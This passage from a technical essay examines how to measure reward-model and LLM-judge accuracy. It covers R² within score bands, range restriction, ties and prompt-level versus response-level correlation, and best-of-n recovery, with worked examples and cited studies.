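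Averaging within bands, by contrast, raises r², so the 0.886 that Zhang and colleagues reported for group averages is weak evidence of how well a model predicts scores for single responses. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 responses into tenths by predicted score, averages the predicted and actual scores in each tenth, and computes r² from the ten pairs of averages. The stronger model would get about 0.99 and the weaker one about 0.97. A plot of band averages is still a good way to see whether the relation is linear.

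### Samples made of extremes

Psychologists have long recruited only the people with the highest and lowest scores on a test. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the practice to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five children judged most intelligent in a class of 32 with the six judged least intelligent. Researchers do this to increase statistical power. If a study is limited to 100 participants, taking them from the two ends gives the best chance of detecting a relation. For a simple comparison of the two groups, the best choice is roughly the top and bottom 27 percent.

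Sampling extreme groups is useful for detecting a relation but not for measuring its strength. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations at each of 51 true correlations and found that extreme groups exaggerated the correlation almost everywhere between 0 and 1. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) puts the largest exaggeration near a correlation of 0.5. If researchers keep only the top and bottom quarters, the formula raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.62 and r² from 0.25 to 0.38.

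The same formula can be run backwards to estimate the full-range figure:

r² = r²(band) / [r²(band) + u²(1 − r²(band))]

The correction brings an r² of 0.52 on pooled extreme tenths back to 0.25. Preacher and colleagues trace it to a 1903 paper by Karl Pearson and write that they had not seen anyone use it in recent work with extreme groups. They also recommend reporting the raw slope, since selecting on the predictor doesn't change it. Both remedies assume a linear relationship, which can't be tested without data from the middle of the range. For example, a reward model might separate terrible answers from excellent ones but give nearly random scores to everything in between.

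A developer can still use a small sample of extremes as a first check. If the reward model can't distinguish the best responses from the worst, a larger test isn't worth paying for. Labeling the whole range and then discarding the middle saves no money, because the developer has already paid for those labels.

In machine translation, a few extreme systems can have the same effect without anyone choosing them. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reexamined an annual competition in which researchers correlate automatic metrics with average human scores for whole translation systems. English to German had 22 systems, two of which were outliers. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the outliers. The correlation for BLEU, the most widely used metric, fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

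An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is on the other systems. For translation from Gujarati to English, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 with all eleven systems and 0.82 without one outlier, which it had scored inaccurately. Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human scores alone, because a point far from the trend may be an error that the test should reveal. They used medians so that the outliers couldn't distort the cutoff.

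Ranking accuracy has the same weakness. Gehrmann describes RewardBench-M, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether reward models can identify which of two translations people rated higher. It classifies pairs as easy or hard by the gap between their human scores. All the models tested were nearly perfect on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, GPT-4o, one of the two strongest, was right 61 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the languages. Accuracy can drop like this even if the model's errors are no larger. In the worked example, the stronger reward model would correctly order about 97 percent of independently drawn pairs whose actual scores are two standard deviations apart, but only about 68 percent of pairs half a standard deviation apart.

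### Does accuracy really fall at the top?

Researchers in automatic summarisation have argued over whether their metrics fail on good summaries or only appear to because good summaries are so similar. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) observed that researchers were choosing metrics by their agreement with human ratings from 2008 and 2009, when summarisation systems were much weaker. He had no human ratings of better summaries, so he tested whether the metrics agreed with one another.

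Peyrard used a search algorithm to generate 160,523 summaries, ranging from random selections of sentences to the highest-scoring summaries it could find for each metric. The top range contained every summary that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. He measured agreement between metrics with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and a variant of it also accepts similar words. The τ between these two metrics was 0.77 over the whole range and 0.02 in the top range. For some pairs of metrics it was negative.

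Peyrard considered range restriction as the explanation for the metrics' disagreement and rejected it. His top range covered 38 percent of the scale, while the older human-rated summaries covered 35 percent, and the metrics agreed well on those. But his selection rule could have created disagreement by itself. A summary that one metric scored poorly entered the top range only if another metric scored it highly, which lowers the correlation between metrics.

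Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment with bands of equal width. They averaged the metric scores for each summary and divided each document's range of averages into thirds. On the same 2008 and 2009 topics, τ between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, a metric that compares meanings, was 0.66 over the whole range, but 0.24 in the low third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. They found the same pattern on a large collection of news articles and concluded that the width of the range matters more than whether its scores are high or low.

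Selecting by an average of the metrics also lowers their agreement, but it does so in all three thirds, so the comparison between thirds is fairer than Peyrard's. The results still differed between pairs of metrics. On the news articles, from the low third to the top third, τ between ROUGE-1 and a metric based on word-pair frequencies was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.16, while τ between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Bhandari and colleagues also left out correlations that weren't statistically significant, which probably made the remaining figures too high. Neither experiment included human ratings of the top summaries, so neither can show which metrics were right.

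Mathur and colleagues met the same problem in machine translation. An earlier analysis had found that for seven of 18 language pairs, metrics agreed less with human scores as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and the correlation was near zero or negative for the best four. That analysis changed both the number of systems and their quality, whereas Mathur and colleagues kept the number fixed and moved a window from the worst systems to the best. They found no consistent trend with quality. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, which shows that changing one system in a group of four can reverse the result.

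A low correlation within a narrow score range is weak evidence for or against the claim that reward models are less reliable at high scores. The accuracy figures common in reward-model research add little evidence because, as Gehrmann points out, benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 don't check the calibration of a reward model's scores. Testing the claim requires comparing prediction errors across score ranges.

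### Why the bands should use predicted scores

Defining the top band by actual score gives badly misleading R² values, even though that band contains the responses that really are best. In the worked example, the stronger reward model has an R² of 0.23 in the top tenth by predicted score but about −2.85 in the top tenth by actual score.

The cause is regression to the mean. A response's actual score is the prediction plus an error, which includes random variation in the rating and any quality the reward model can't detect. Responses with the highest actual scores therefore tend to have large positive errors. In the example, the top tenth by actual score averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, but the predictions for those responses average only 1.12. This gap of 0.63 appears even though the reward model is perfectly calibrated. In the bottom tenth by actual score, the predictions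 would be 0.63 too high on average.

The calculation for R² goes as follows. For a response with actual score s, the average prediction is 0.64s and the predictions vary around it with a variance of 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23. The average of s² in the top tenth is 3.25, so the average squared error is

0.23 + 0.36² × 3.25 = 0.65

The variance of the actual scores in the band is only 0.17. R-squared is therefore 1 − 0.65/0.17, or −2.85 using the unrounded inputs. Most of the loss, about 2.36, comes from the gap between the average predicted score and the average actual score.

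Grouping responses by actual score can even favour the worse of two reward models. Suppose a second reward model ranks responses identically but spreads its scores as widely as the raters do. Its predictions are too extreme, so its overall R² is 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the calibrated model. In the top tenth by actual score, however, its R² is −1.90, compared with −2.85 for the calibrated model, because its exaggerated scores happen to be closer to the actual scores that luck has pushed up. In the top tenth by predicted score, the second model does worse, with an R² of −0.05 compared with 0.23.

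Preacher and colleagues describe a similar problem in measuring reliability. They calculated the effect of keeping only the quarter of people with the highest observed scores on a 15-question test. In that group, true ability and measurement error correlated at −0.62, although they are uncorrelated in the whole population. Two definitions of reliability that normally agree gave −0.23 and 1.75, though reliability should lie between 0 and 1.

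Bands by predicted score avoid this because the reward model assigns its scores without using the labels. If the model is calibrated, its errors average zero in each band. These bands also suit the work of developers, who know only the predicted score when they choose or filter responses.

Actual scores are still useful for measuring how many of the best responses the reward model ranks highly. A tester can count how many responses in the top tenth by actual score are also in the top tenth by predicted score, but should not present this overlap as R² for good responses. With correct-or-incorrect labels, R² within a band of actual scores is undefined, because every response in the band has the same label and there is no variation to explain.

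### Finding a real failure

For a reward model with an overall r² of 0.64, the formula gives an R² of 0.23 in the top tenth by predicted score, so a value that low there isn't a sign of failure. A reward model can also fail badly in the top tenth with little effect on the overall figure. The table shows three failures confined to the top tenth. Mean error is the average of actual minus predicted score, and slope is the average rise in actual score per extra point of predicted score.

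| Top tenth by predicted score | Mean error | Slope | Residual spread | R² in the band | Overall R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted by the formula | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Larger random errors | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Order carries no information | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.30 | 0.63 |
| Predictions too high by 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.54 | 0.54 |

With larger random errors, the average squared error in the top tenth rises from 0.36 to 1. But these are only a tenth of the responses, so the overall average rises only from 0.36 to 0.42. The actual scores also vary more, which offsets part of the effect on R². The overall R² falls by 0.04, which is less than the uncertainty in most tests.

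The third row is more serious for someone choosing among the best responses. The predicted scores of those responses no longer help identify which is better, yet the overall R² falls by less than 0.02. Residual spread also changes little, from 0.60 to 0.68, because the predictions in the band were already close together. The problem is clear from the slope, which drops from 1 to 0.

A constant error in the top tenth of scores is easier to notice in the overall R-squared. Within that tenth, the error affects which responses pass a fixed threshold, but not the choice among responses.

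To tell the two explanations apart, the tester calculates r² for the whole sample and u² for the band, uses the formula to find the expected r²(band), and compares it with the observed value. If the two values are close, the narrow range accounts for the drop. If the observed value is much lower, one of the assumptions has failed, and the tester can usually tell which one from the slope and residual spread.

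The overall r² already includes any failure in the band, so the comparison is slightly too lenient. For example, if random errors are larger in the top tenth and the overall r² is 0.60, the formula predicts an r² of about 0.20 for that band, while the calculation from the original model gives 0.23. The observed value would be 0.10. Estimating the line and the residual spread from the other nine tenths removes this problem.

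### What to report for each band

Each band needs counts of prompts and responses, the mean error, the slope, the residual spread, and R² with a confidence interval.

The interval for R² in a narrow score band is wide. With 100 independent responses and an r² of 0.23, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.38. If larger errors had lowered r² to 0.10, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.23. The intervals overlap, so r² from 100 responses may not show that the average squared error has nearly tripled.

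Residual spread is much easier to estimate. With 100 responses and roughly normal errors, an estimated spread of 0.6 has an interval from about 0.53 to 0.70, and an estimate of 1.0 has one from about 0.88 to 1.16. The slope is less certain, and a slope of 1 in the top tenth would have an interval from about 0.64 to 1.36, which still excludes 0.

In a sample of 1,000 responses, only 100 fall in the top tenth. Having 400 in that band would narrow the interval for an r² of 0.23 to about 0.16 to 0.31, but reaching 400 by enlarging the whole sample means labelling 4,000 responses. The tester can label fewer by scoring a large pool with the reward model, which takes little compute, and labelling extra responses from the top of it. Selecting responses by predicted score doesn't bias the slope or the residual spread in the band. It would distort the overall R², so the tester should weight each response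 in inverse proportion to its chance of being labelled. If responses in the top tenth were four times as likely to be labelled as the others, each counts a quarter as much.

The tester should choose the bands before looking at the labels and keep the cutoffs fixed. With ten bands, each with an independent 95 percent interval, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one interval misses the true value. The band with the lowest R² is likely to be low partly by chance, so a developer who mainly cares about the top tenth should say so in advance. The tester should also calculate the noise ceiling for each band, because rater error makes up a larger share of the variation when actual scores are close together.

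### Scores piled up at the top of the scale

The worked example puts no upper limit on scores, but a 1-to-5 rating scale does. If raters give both a good answer and an outstanding one a 5, the labels don't record the difference. R² in the top band then falls even if the reward model ranks the two answers correctly.

Suppose the top band has 100 responses, 80 rated 5 and 20 rated 4. The average is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A reward model that predicted 4.8 for all of them would have a residual spread of 0.4 and an R² of 0. If the same model had a residual spread of 0.6 in a middle band where actual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, its R² there would be 0.44. Judged by residual spread alone, the model would look better in the top band, even though it gives every response there the same score.

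When many responses get the maximum score, the report for each band should include the standard deviation of the actual scores and the share of responses that got the maximum. The same applies to correct-or-incorrect labels, which vary less when most responses are correct. For a calibrated reward model, the standard deviation of the residuals is 0.5 among responses with a 50 percent predicted chance of being correct and 0.22 among those with a 95 percent chance. This drop doesn't mean that the reward model ranks those responses better.

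A maximum score also makes the relationship between predicted and actual reward nonlinear. Because ratings level off near the maximum of 5, a linear mapping fitted to the whole range may predict 5.3 for the best responses, which is at least 0.3 too high. A curve that levels off can correct the mean error, but it can't recover differences that the raters never recorded. A slope near 0 in this score range could come from the rating scale as easily as from the reward model.

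The tester can find out only by collecting better labels, either by asking people to compare pairs of responses that both received a 5 or by having experts rate those responses on a finer scale. Averaging several ratings helps if raters disagree about which responses deserve a 5, but not if every rater gives them all a 5.

Predicted scores can also cluster. The bunched video ratings that Tang and colleagues found were mostly near the top of the scale. Even with written criteria, two-thirds of the video pairs they compared were tied when the models wrote out their scores. Tang and colleagues instead averaged the ratings from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Probabilities of 70 percent on 5, 20 percent on 4 and 10 percent on 3 give an average of 4.6, while 50, 40 and 10 percent give 4.4. The most likely written score is 5 in both cases, so using written scores would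 hide the difference.

Ties also make the top tenth ambiguous. If 30 percent of responses share the highest predicted score, no cutoff can separate the top tenth, and picking a tenth of all responses at random from the tie would give a different R² each time. The band should include every tied response, with its actual size noted. Predicted scores within this band don't vary, so u² is 0 and the squared correlation is undefined.

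*CogEvol* describes the same problem during reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm compares eight responses to each prompt. If all eight have the same score, there is no difference to learn from. *CogEvol* added random changes of up to 0.03 to the training signal so that a tie wouldn't reduce it to zero, but these changes don't show which response is better. In one run with prompts written in a single style, the eight responses converged on similar scores, and within 200 steps the model was performing worse than before reinforcement learning began.

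## Separating differences between prompts from differences between responses

Most tests contain several responses to each of many prompts. Actual scores differ between prompts, because the reference policy does better on some than on others, and between responses to the same prompt. A reward model can predict one kind of difference well and the other poorly. A pooled R², calculated over all the responses at once, combines its accuracy on both.

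Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each. The responses to an easy prompt have actual scores of 4 and 5, and the responses to a hard prompt have 1 and 2. The reward model predicts 5 and 4 for the easy prompt and 2 and 1 for the hard one. Every prediction is off by one point, so SSE is 4, SST is 10 and R² is 0.6. But the reward model ranks both pairs backwards, so a developer using it for best-of-2 would keep the worse response both times.

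### Prompt averages and deviations

To separate the two abilities, write each score as the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average:

s = mₛ + dₛ

p = mₚ + dₚ

The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages, and the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(p, s) = Cov(mₚ, mₛ) + Cov(dₚ, dₛ)

The variances split in the same way. Let bₛ be the share of the variance in actual scores that lies between prompts, and bₚ the same share for predicted scores. Then the pooled correlation is

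r = r(between) × √(bₚbₛ) + r(within) × √((1 − bₚ)(1 − bₛ))

where r(between) is the correlation between the prompt averages and r(within), the within-prompt correlation, is the correlation between the deviations. R² splits more simply, into a weighted average:

R² = bₛ × R²(between) + (1 − bₛ) × R²(within)

The weights depend only on the actual scores. In the example, nine-tenths of their variation lies between the two prompts. R²(between) is 1, because the reward model predicts both averages exactly, and R²(within) is −3. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

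A prompt's average reward over a few responses partly reflects differences between those responses. With two responses per prompt, prompts would appear to account for about half of the total variation even if they were all equally difficult. The intraclass correlation, calculated with responses grouped by prompt, removes this effect from the variance shares.

The between-prompt correlation has the same problem. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that each prompt's average predicted reward correlated with its average human rating at 0.36 to 0.55 across six reward models. When they paired the prediction for one response with the rating of the other, all six correlations were within 0.08 of zero. The reward models had predicted which individual responses were good, and averaging made this look like an ability to predict which prompts get good answers.

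### A test on best-of-4

Best-of-n chooses between responses to the same prompt, so only the differences between those responses matter. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how well a language model makes such choices. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each from Llama models. Two responses came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5, as the judge, scored each response from 0 to 100.

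The actual scores were labels between 0 and 1 that came with the responses from an earlier evaluation pipeline. Landesberg took them as given, so his results measure agreement with those labels, including any errors in them.

Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 (r² = 0.22). The within-prompt correlation was 0.27 (r² = 0.07). Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels.

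Putting these figures into the formula for r gives a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. Of the pooled correlation of 0.47, about 0.41 comes from differences between prompts and 0.06 from differences between responses. A judge with the same prompt averages but random deviations from them would still have a pooled r² of about 0.17. If its deviations matched the labels perfectly, the pooled r² would rise only to about 0.40, so the difference between being useless and being perfect at choosing a response covers less than a quarter of the R² scale.

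Responses to the same prompt are also more alike than responses to different prompts, and a narrower range alone lowers correlation. But narrowing the range of predicted scores should not change the slope, and here the slope fell too. Landesberg's figures imply that when the judge scored one response ten points above another, its label was on average about 0.08 higher in the pooled data, but only about 0.04 higher among responses to the same prompt.

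To measure what the judge's choices were worth, Landesberg calculated recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (J − A) / (B − A)

J is the average actual score of the responses the judge picks, A is the average for random picks, and B is the average for the best response to each prompt. Suppose four responses to a prompt have actual scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0. Picking the 0.90 response gives a recovery of 1. Picking the 0.70 response gives −0.27, because 0.70 is below the average.

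GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 18.9 to 23.3. It picked the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, r(within), if predicted and actual scores are both normally distributed within each prompt, with no ties. A response predicted to be one standard deviation above its prompt's average is then, on average, r(within) standard deviations above it in actual score. The highest of n predicted scores is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest of n actual scores. The developer therefore gets r(within) times the best possible gain for any n.

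r(within) is easier to interpret than its square because, under the normal model, it equals the share of the possible gain that the developer can expect to get. An r of 0.27 corresponds to an expected 27 percent of that gain, although the equivalent r² of 0.07 sounds close to worthless. The actual share was 21 percent, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to scores that don't fit the normal model.

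He also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation and well below the pooled correlation. The pooled correlation still ranked the judges correctly, but in this sample it exaggerated how much a developer would gain.

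Calibration can widen the gap between pooled correlation and recovery. Landesberg used isotonic regression to fit a non-decreasing mapping to the scores of all five judges. The pooled correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. The mapping keeps the scores in the same order, apart from any ties it creates, so a developer who improves the pooled R² by recalibrating a reward model this way shouldn't expect better results from best-of-n.

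The gap depends on the data. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics prompts collected by Frick and colleagues, with responses labeled correct or incorrect. Only 30 percent of the variance in those labels came from differences between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent.

Within-prompt figures also depend on which responses the tester compares. The Chatbot Arena data include a fifth response to each prompt, from a model told to answer badly. When Landesberg added these responses, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

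The closest match to ordinary best-of-n was a small pilot in which all four responses to a prompt were random samples from one model. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2 percent. The exact values mean little with only 24 prompts, but results on responses from several models may not hold when a developer samples from a single model.

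### Ties from coarse scores

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but in Landesberg's main test it used only about 20 values. As a result, 67 percent of pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores, compared with 16 percent for the labels. On 99 percent of prompts, at least two responses shared the highest score, and the choice between them was random.

How ties are counted can greatly change how accurate a judge appears. When GPT-5's scores for a pair differed, they agreed with the labels 67.6 percent of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowered this to 55.2 percent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rate each HelpSteer response ten times and averaged the ratings, but 36 percent of pairs still tied. The model's accuracy was 75 percent with ties excluded and 48 percent with ties counted as errors.

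Having only 20 possible scores does little harm by itself. In a simulation, Landesberg rounded continuous scores to 20 levels, and recovery fell only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent. With five levels, it fell to 40.8 percent. The larger problem in the real data is that a judge tends to give the same score to answers of similar quality, which are the ones a developer needs to tell apart.

Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores can break some ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points. Other ways of breaking ties can mislead. When Landesberg added response length to the calibration of the five judges, average recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points, but agreement with the labels on pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points.

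Another approach is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score although their labels differed. When it compared the two directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5 percent of its choices were right. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that didn't show up in its separate scores.

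The 61.2 percent should be compared with the 21.1 percent from separate scores on the same pairs, not with the 21.0 percent from the main test. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which GPT-5 almost always rejected.

Evidence on whether pairwise judging also helps with four responses is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but almost none of the prompts had verdicts for all six possible pairs. When Landesberg collected all six, recovery was lower with pairwise judging than with separate scores, at 12.3 against 26.2 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6 against 79.8 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Recovery with GPT-5's separate scores was nearly four times as high on those 40 prompts as in the main test, so the small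 samples are a weak basis for preferring either method.

### What the prompt alone can predict

A predictor can have a high pooled R² without using the content of the responses. If it gave every response the average actual score for its prompt, its R² would be bₛ, the share of the variance in actual scores that lies between prompts. In Landesberg's main test, that would be 0.81, far above GPT-5's r² of 0.22. The predictor would still be useless for best-of-4, because all four responses to each prompt would tie.

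No real predictor has these averages in advance, but Hasanaliyev and colleagues trained a linear predictor to forecast a reward model's average score from only an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its text. They used 4,000 prompts, divided equally among chat, instruction-following, mathematics and coding, and trained on half of them. On the other half, R² was 0.46 to 0.59 for the first reward model, 0.29 to 0.45 for a second and 0.22 to 0.44 for a third.

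Even these figures partly reflect differences between broad categories of prompt. For the second reward model and responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the overall R² was 0.45, but it was 0.60 among coding prompts, 0.24 in chat, 0.09 in instruction-following and −0.21 in mathematics. The predictor captured the difference in scores between mathematics and coding prompts, but among mathematics prompts it did worse than guessing the average.

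It is somewhat surprising that the scores were predictable at all, since training on comparisons leaves the scores for each prompt free to shift by a constant. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate about two possible reasons. Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a reward model towards a single scale. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

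These R² values don't measure the reward model's accuracy, because the target is the model's own average score. Training the predictor on actual scores instead would give a useful baseline. Suppose a predictor given only the prompt has an R² of 0.35 on new prompts and the reward model has 0.40. Most of the reward model's 0.40 could then come from differences between prompts, and the within-prompt correlation would measure how well it distinguishes between responses to the same prompt.

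### When differences between prompts matter

Unlike best-of-n, filtering compares responses across prompts. A developer who keeps the top 30 percent of a pool wants the best responses regardless of prompt, and some prompts have more good responses than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran two experiments to find out how much the between-prompt part of the scores contributes.

In the first experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that differed only in what they learned about each prompt's average rating. The training data were 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned from the correct averages, a second learned from averages shuffled between prompts, and a third had no target for the average. All three learned the correct differences between responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained each version five times at two sizes,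 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and used each to select 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

| Target for prompt averages (1.7 billion parameters) | Within-prompt pair accuracy | Mean rating of selected responses (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.850, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.808. Landesberg's recovery formula, applied to this task, gives 52 percent of the possible gain for the version with correct averages and 39 percent for the version with no target. The version with no target was the best at ranking responses to the same prompt but selected the lowest-rated set. At 0.6 billion parameters, it again had the highest pair accuracy, and the version with correct averages again selected the highest-rated set. The version with correct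 averages also beat both alternatives in all five training runs at each size.

The second experiment changed the scores of existing reward models without retraining them. For each of HelpSteer's 378 validation prompts, two small language models wrote twelve new responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged each reward model's scores for the new responses and subtracted that average from its scores for the original responses. This leaves the ranking of the original responses to each prompt unchanged.

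The mean rating of the selected responses nevertheless fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose selected responses had averaged 3.27, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting the averages removed about three-quarters of that advantage. It also replaced half of the model's selected responses, and the replacements had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the responses they replaced.

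Selection also got worse on an instruction-following test in which a program checked the responses. The share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six reward models. The results were weaker on news summaries, where selection got clearly worse for four of the six models.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also selected responses using only one part of the score at a time. For two of the six reward models, selecting by the prompt's average score gave better responses than selecting by the deviation. For the other four, the deviation worked better. The full score worked better than either part for all six.

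The pooled figure is informative for this use. After a linear mapping fitted on other prompts, the six reward models had R² values of 0.18 to 0.40 against HelpSteer's ratings. Ranking the models by R² gives the same order as ranking them by the mean rating of the responses they selected (3.20 to 3.33), apart from ties in R² after rounding. However, six models are a small sample, both measures use the same ratings, and the two models with the highest R² were also trained on HelpSteer.

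Large differences between prompts in the predicted scores aren't always useful. In HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly varies from prompt to prompt. The estimated between-prompt share of the variance (the intraclass correlation) is −0.01, and such estimates can be slightly negative by chance. For the same six reward models' scores, the share was 0.34 to 0.64. Filtering that dataset by predicted score would therefore favor some prompts over others with almost no support from the human ratings. In HelpSteer, where the second experiment found a loss for every model, the share for the human ratings was 0.26.

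A developer can sometimes correct the differences between prompts separately from the differences between responses. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) did this for document search, where queries take the place of prompts. A language model first compared the documents for each query, which gave a detailed ranking but no common scale across queries. It then checked every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the document directly answers the question. The answers set the offset and spread of each query's scores without changing the order of its documents. The rank correlation between queries' mean scores and their mean human grades rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

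Better data selection may not produce a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned language models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no difference between the resulting models. But the judges were unreliable, often changing their verdict when the two responses swapped places, so the result doesn't show that the filters are equally good.

### Choosing the figure by intended use

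The right figure depends on which scores the developer will compare:

| Intended use | Figure to rely on |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or any other choice among responses to one prompt | Within-prompt r, with the share of ties and recovery |
| Reinforcement learning | Within-prompt r |
| Keeping the top part of a pool drawn from many prompts | Pooled r², with the within-prompt and between-prompt figures beside it |
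| Keeping every response above a fixed score | Pooled R², without refitting the mapping on the test data |
| Finding prompts that the reference policy answers badly | Between-prompt r, using different responses for the two averages |

Reinforcement learning should be grouped with best-of-n because the model in training doesn't choose its prompts. Landesberg also groups them, but only by analogy, since he didn't train any models.

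A developer who is filtering data can use the two correlations to decide what to fix. If the within-prompt correlation is high and the between-prompt correlation is low, the reward model can still choose among responses to the same prompt, so the developer can keep the best response to each prompt instead of filtering the whole pool. If only the between-prompt correlation is high, the filter will mostly choose between prompts rather than between responses, and the developer should check that the selected data still cover the subjects the trained model needs.

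## Judging the top of the range, where selection happens

The probability that best-of-n picks a response in the top tenth of the reference policy's responses to a prompt, ranked by predicted score, is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 19 percent for n = 2, 81 percent for n = 16 and 99.9 percent for n = 64. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring responses more common.

Because R² weights errors by how often they occur in the test sample, a reward model can have a high R² and still be wrong about most of the responses a developer will select. A low R² in a narrow top band may only reflect the narrow range, but a real failure there can lead the developer to select poor responses.

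### Two reward models with the same R-squared

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much misranking in different parts of the range harms reinforcement learning. Their Theorem 1 starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength β. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(p/β), where p is the predicted score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, this factor is 148 times as large for a response that scores 1.0 as for one that scores 0.5. A smaller β weakens the penalty and strengthens optimisation.

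The theorem makes two assumptions about the scores:

- For each prompt, the actual scores of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An actual score of 0.9 then means that a response is better than 90 percent of what the reference policy writes, and the average actual score after training is also the win rate against the reference policy.
- The predicted scores are a rearrangement of the actual ones. The reward model gives out the same set of scores, possibly to the wrong responses, and the predicted score depends on nothing except the actual score.

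Let g(u) be the actual score of the responses that the reward model scores at u. The theorem gives

average actual score after training = ∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

The KL divergence depends only on β, because every reward model of this kind has the same distribution of scores. When β is small, the divergence is roughly log(1/β) − 1. Two reward models with the same β can therefore be compared at the same distance from the reference policy.

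Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to reward models that reverse the order of one part of the range and score the rest correctly. If the model reverses the top share c, the best response gets a predicted score of 1 − c, and a response with an actual score just above 1 − c gets a predicted score of almost 1. They also applied it to models that reverse the bottom share c in the same way.

They don't report R² for these reward models, but it follows from their definitions. In a reversed band, each prediction misses by twice the response's distance from the middle of the band. The average squared distance from the middle of a band of width c is c²/12, so the average squared error in the band is c²/3. The band contains a share c of the responses, which makes the average over all responses c³/3. The variance of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/12. So

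R² = 1 − (c³/3) / (1/12) = 1 − 4c³

R² doesn't depend on the position of the band. With c = 0.2, it is 0.968 whether the reward model reverses the order of the best fifth of responses or the worst fifth. Under very strong optimisation, all the probability moves to the response with a predicted score of 1. That response has an actual score of 0.8 if the model reverses the best fifth, and 1 if it reverses the worst fifth.

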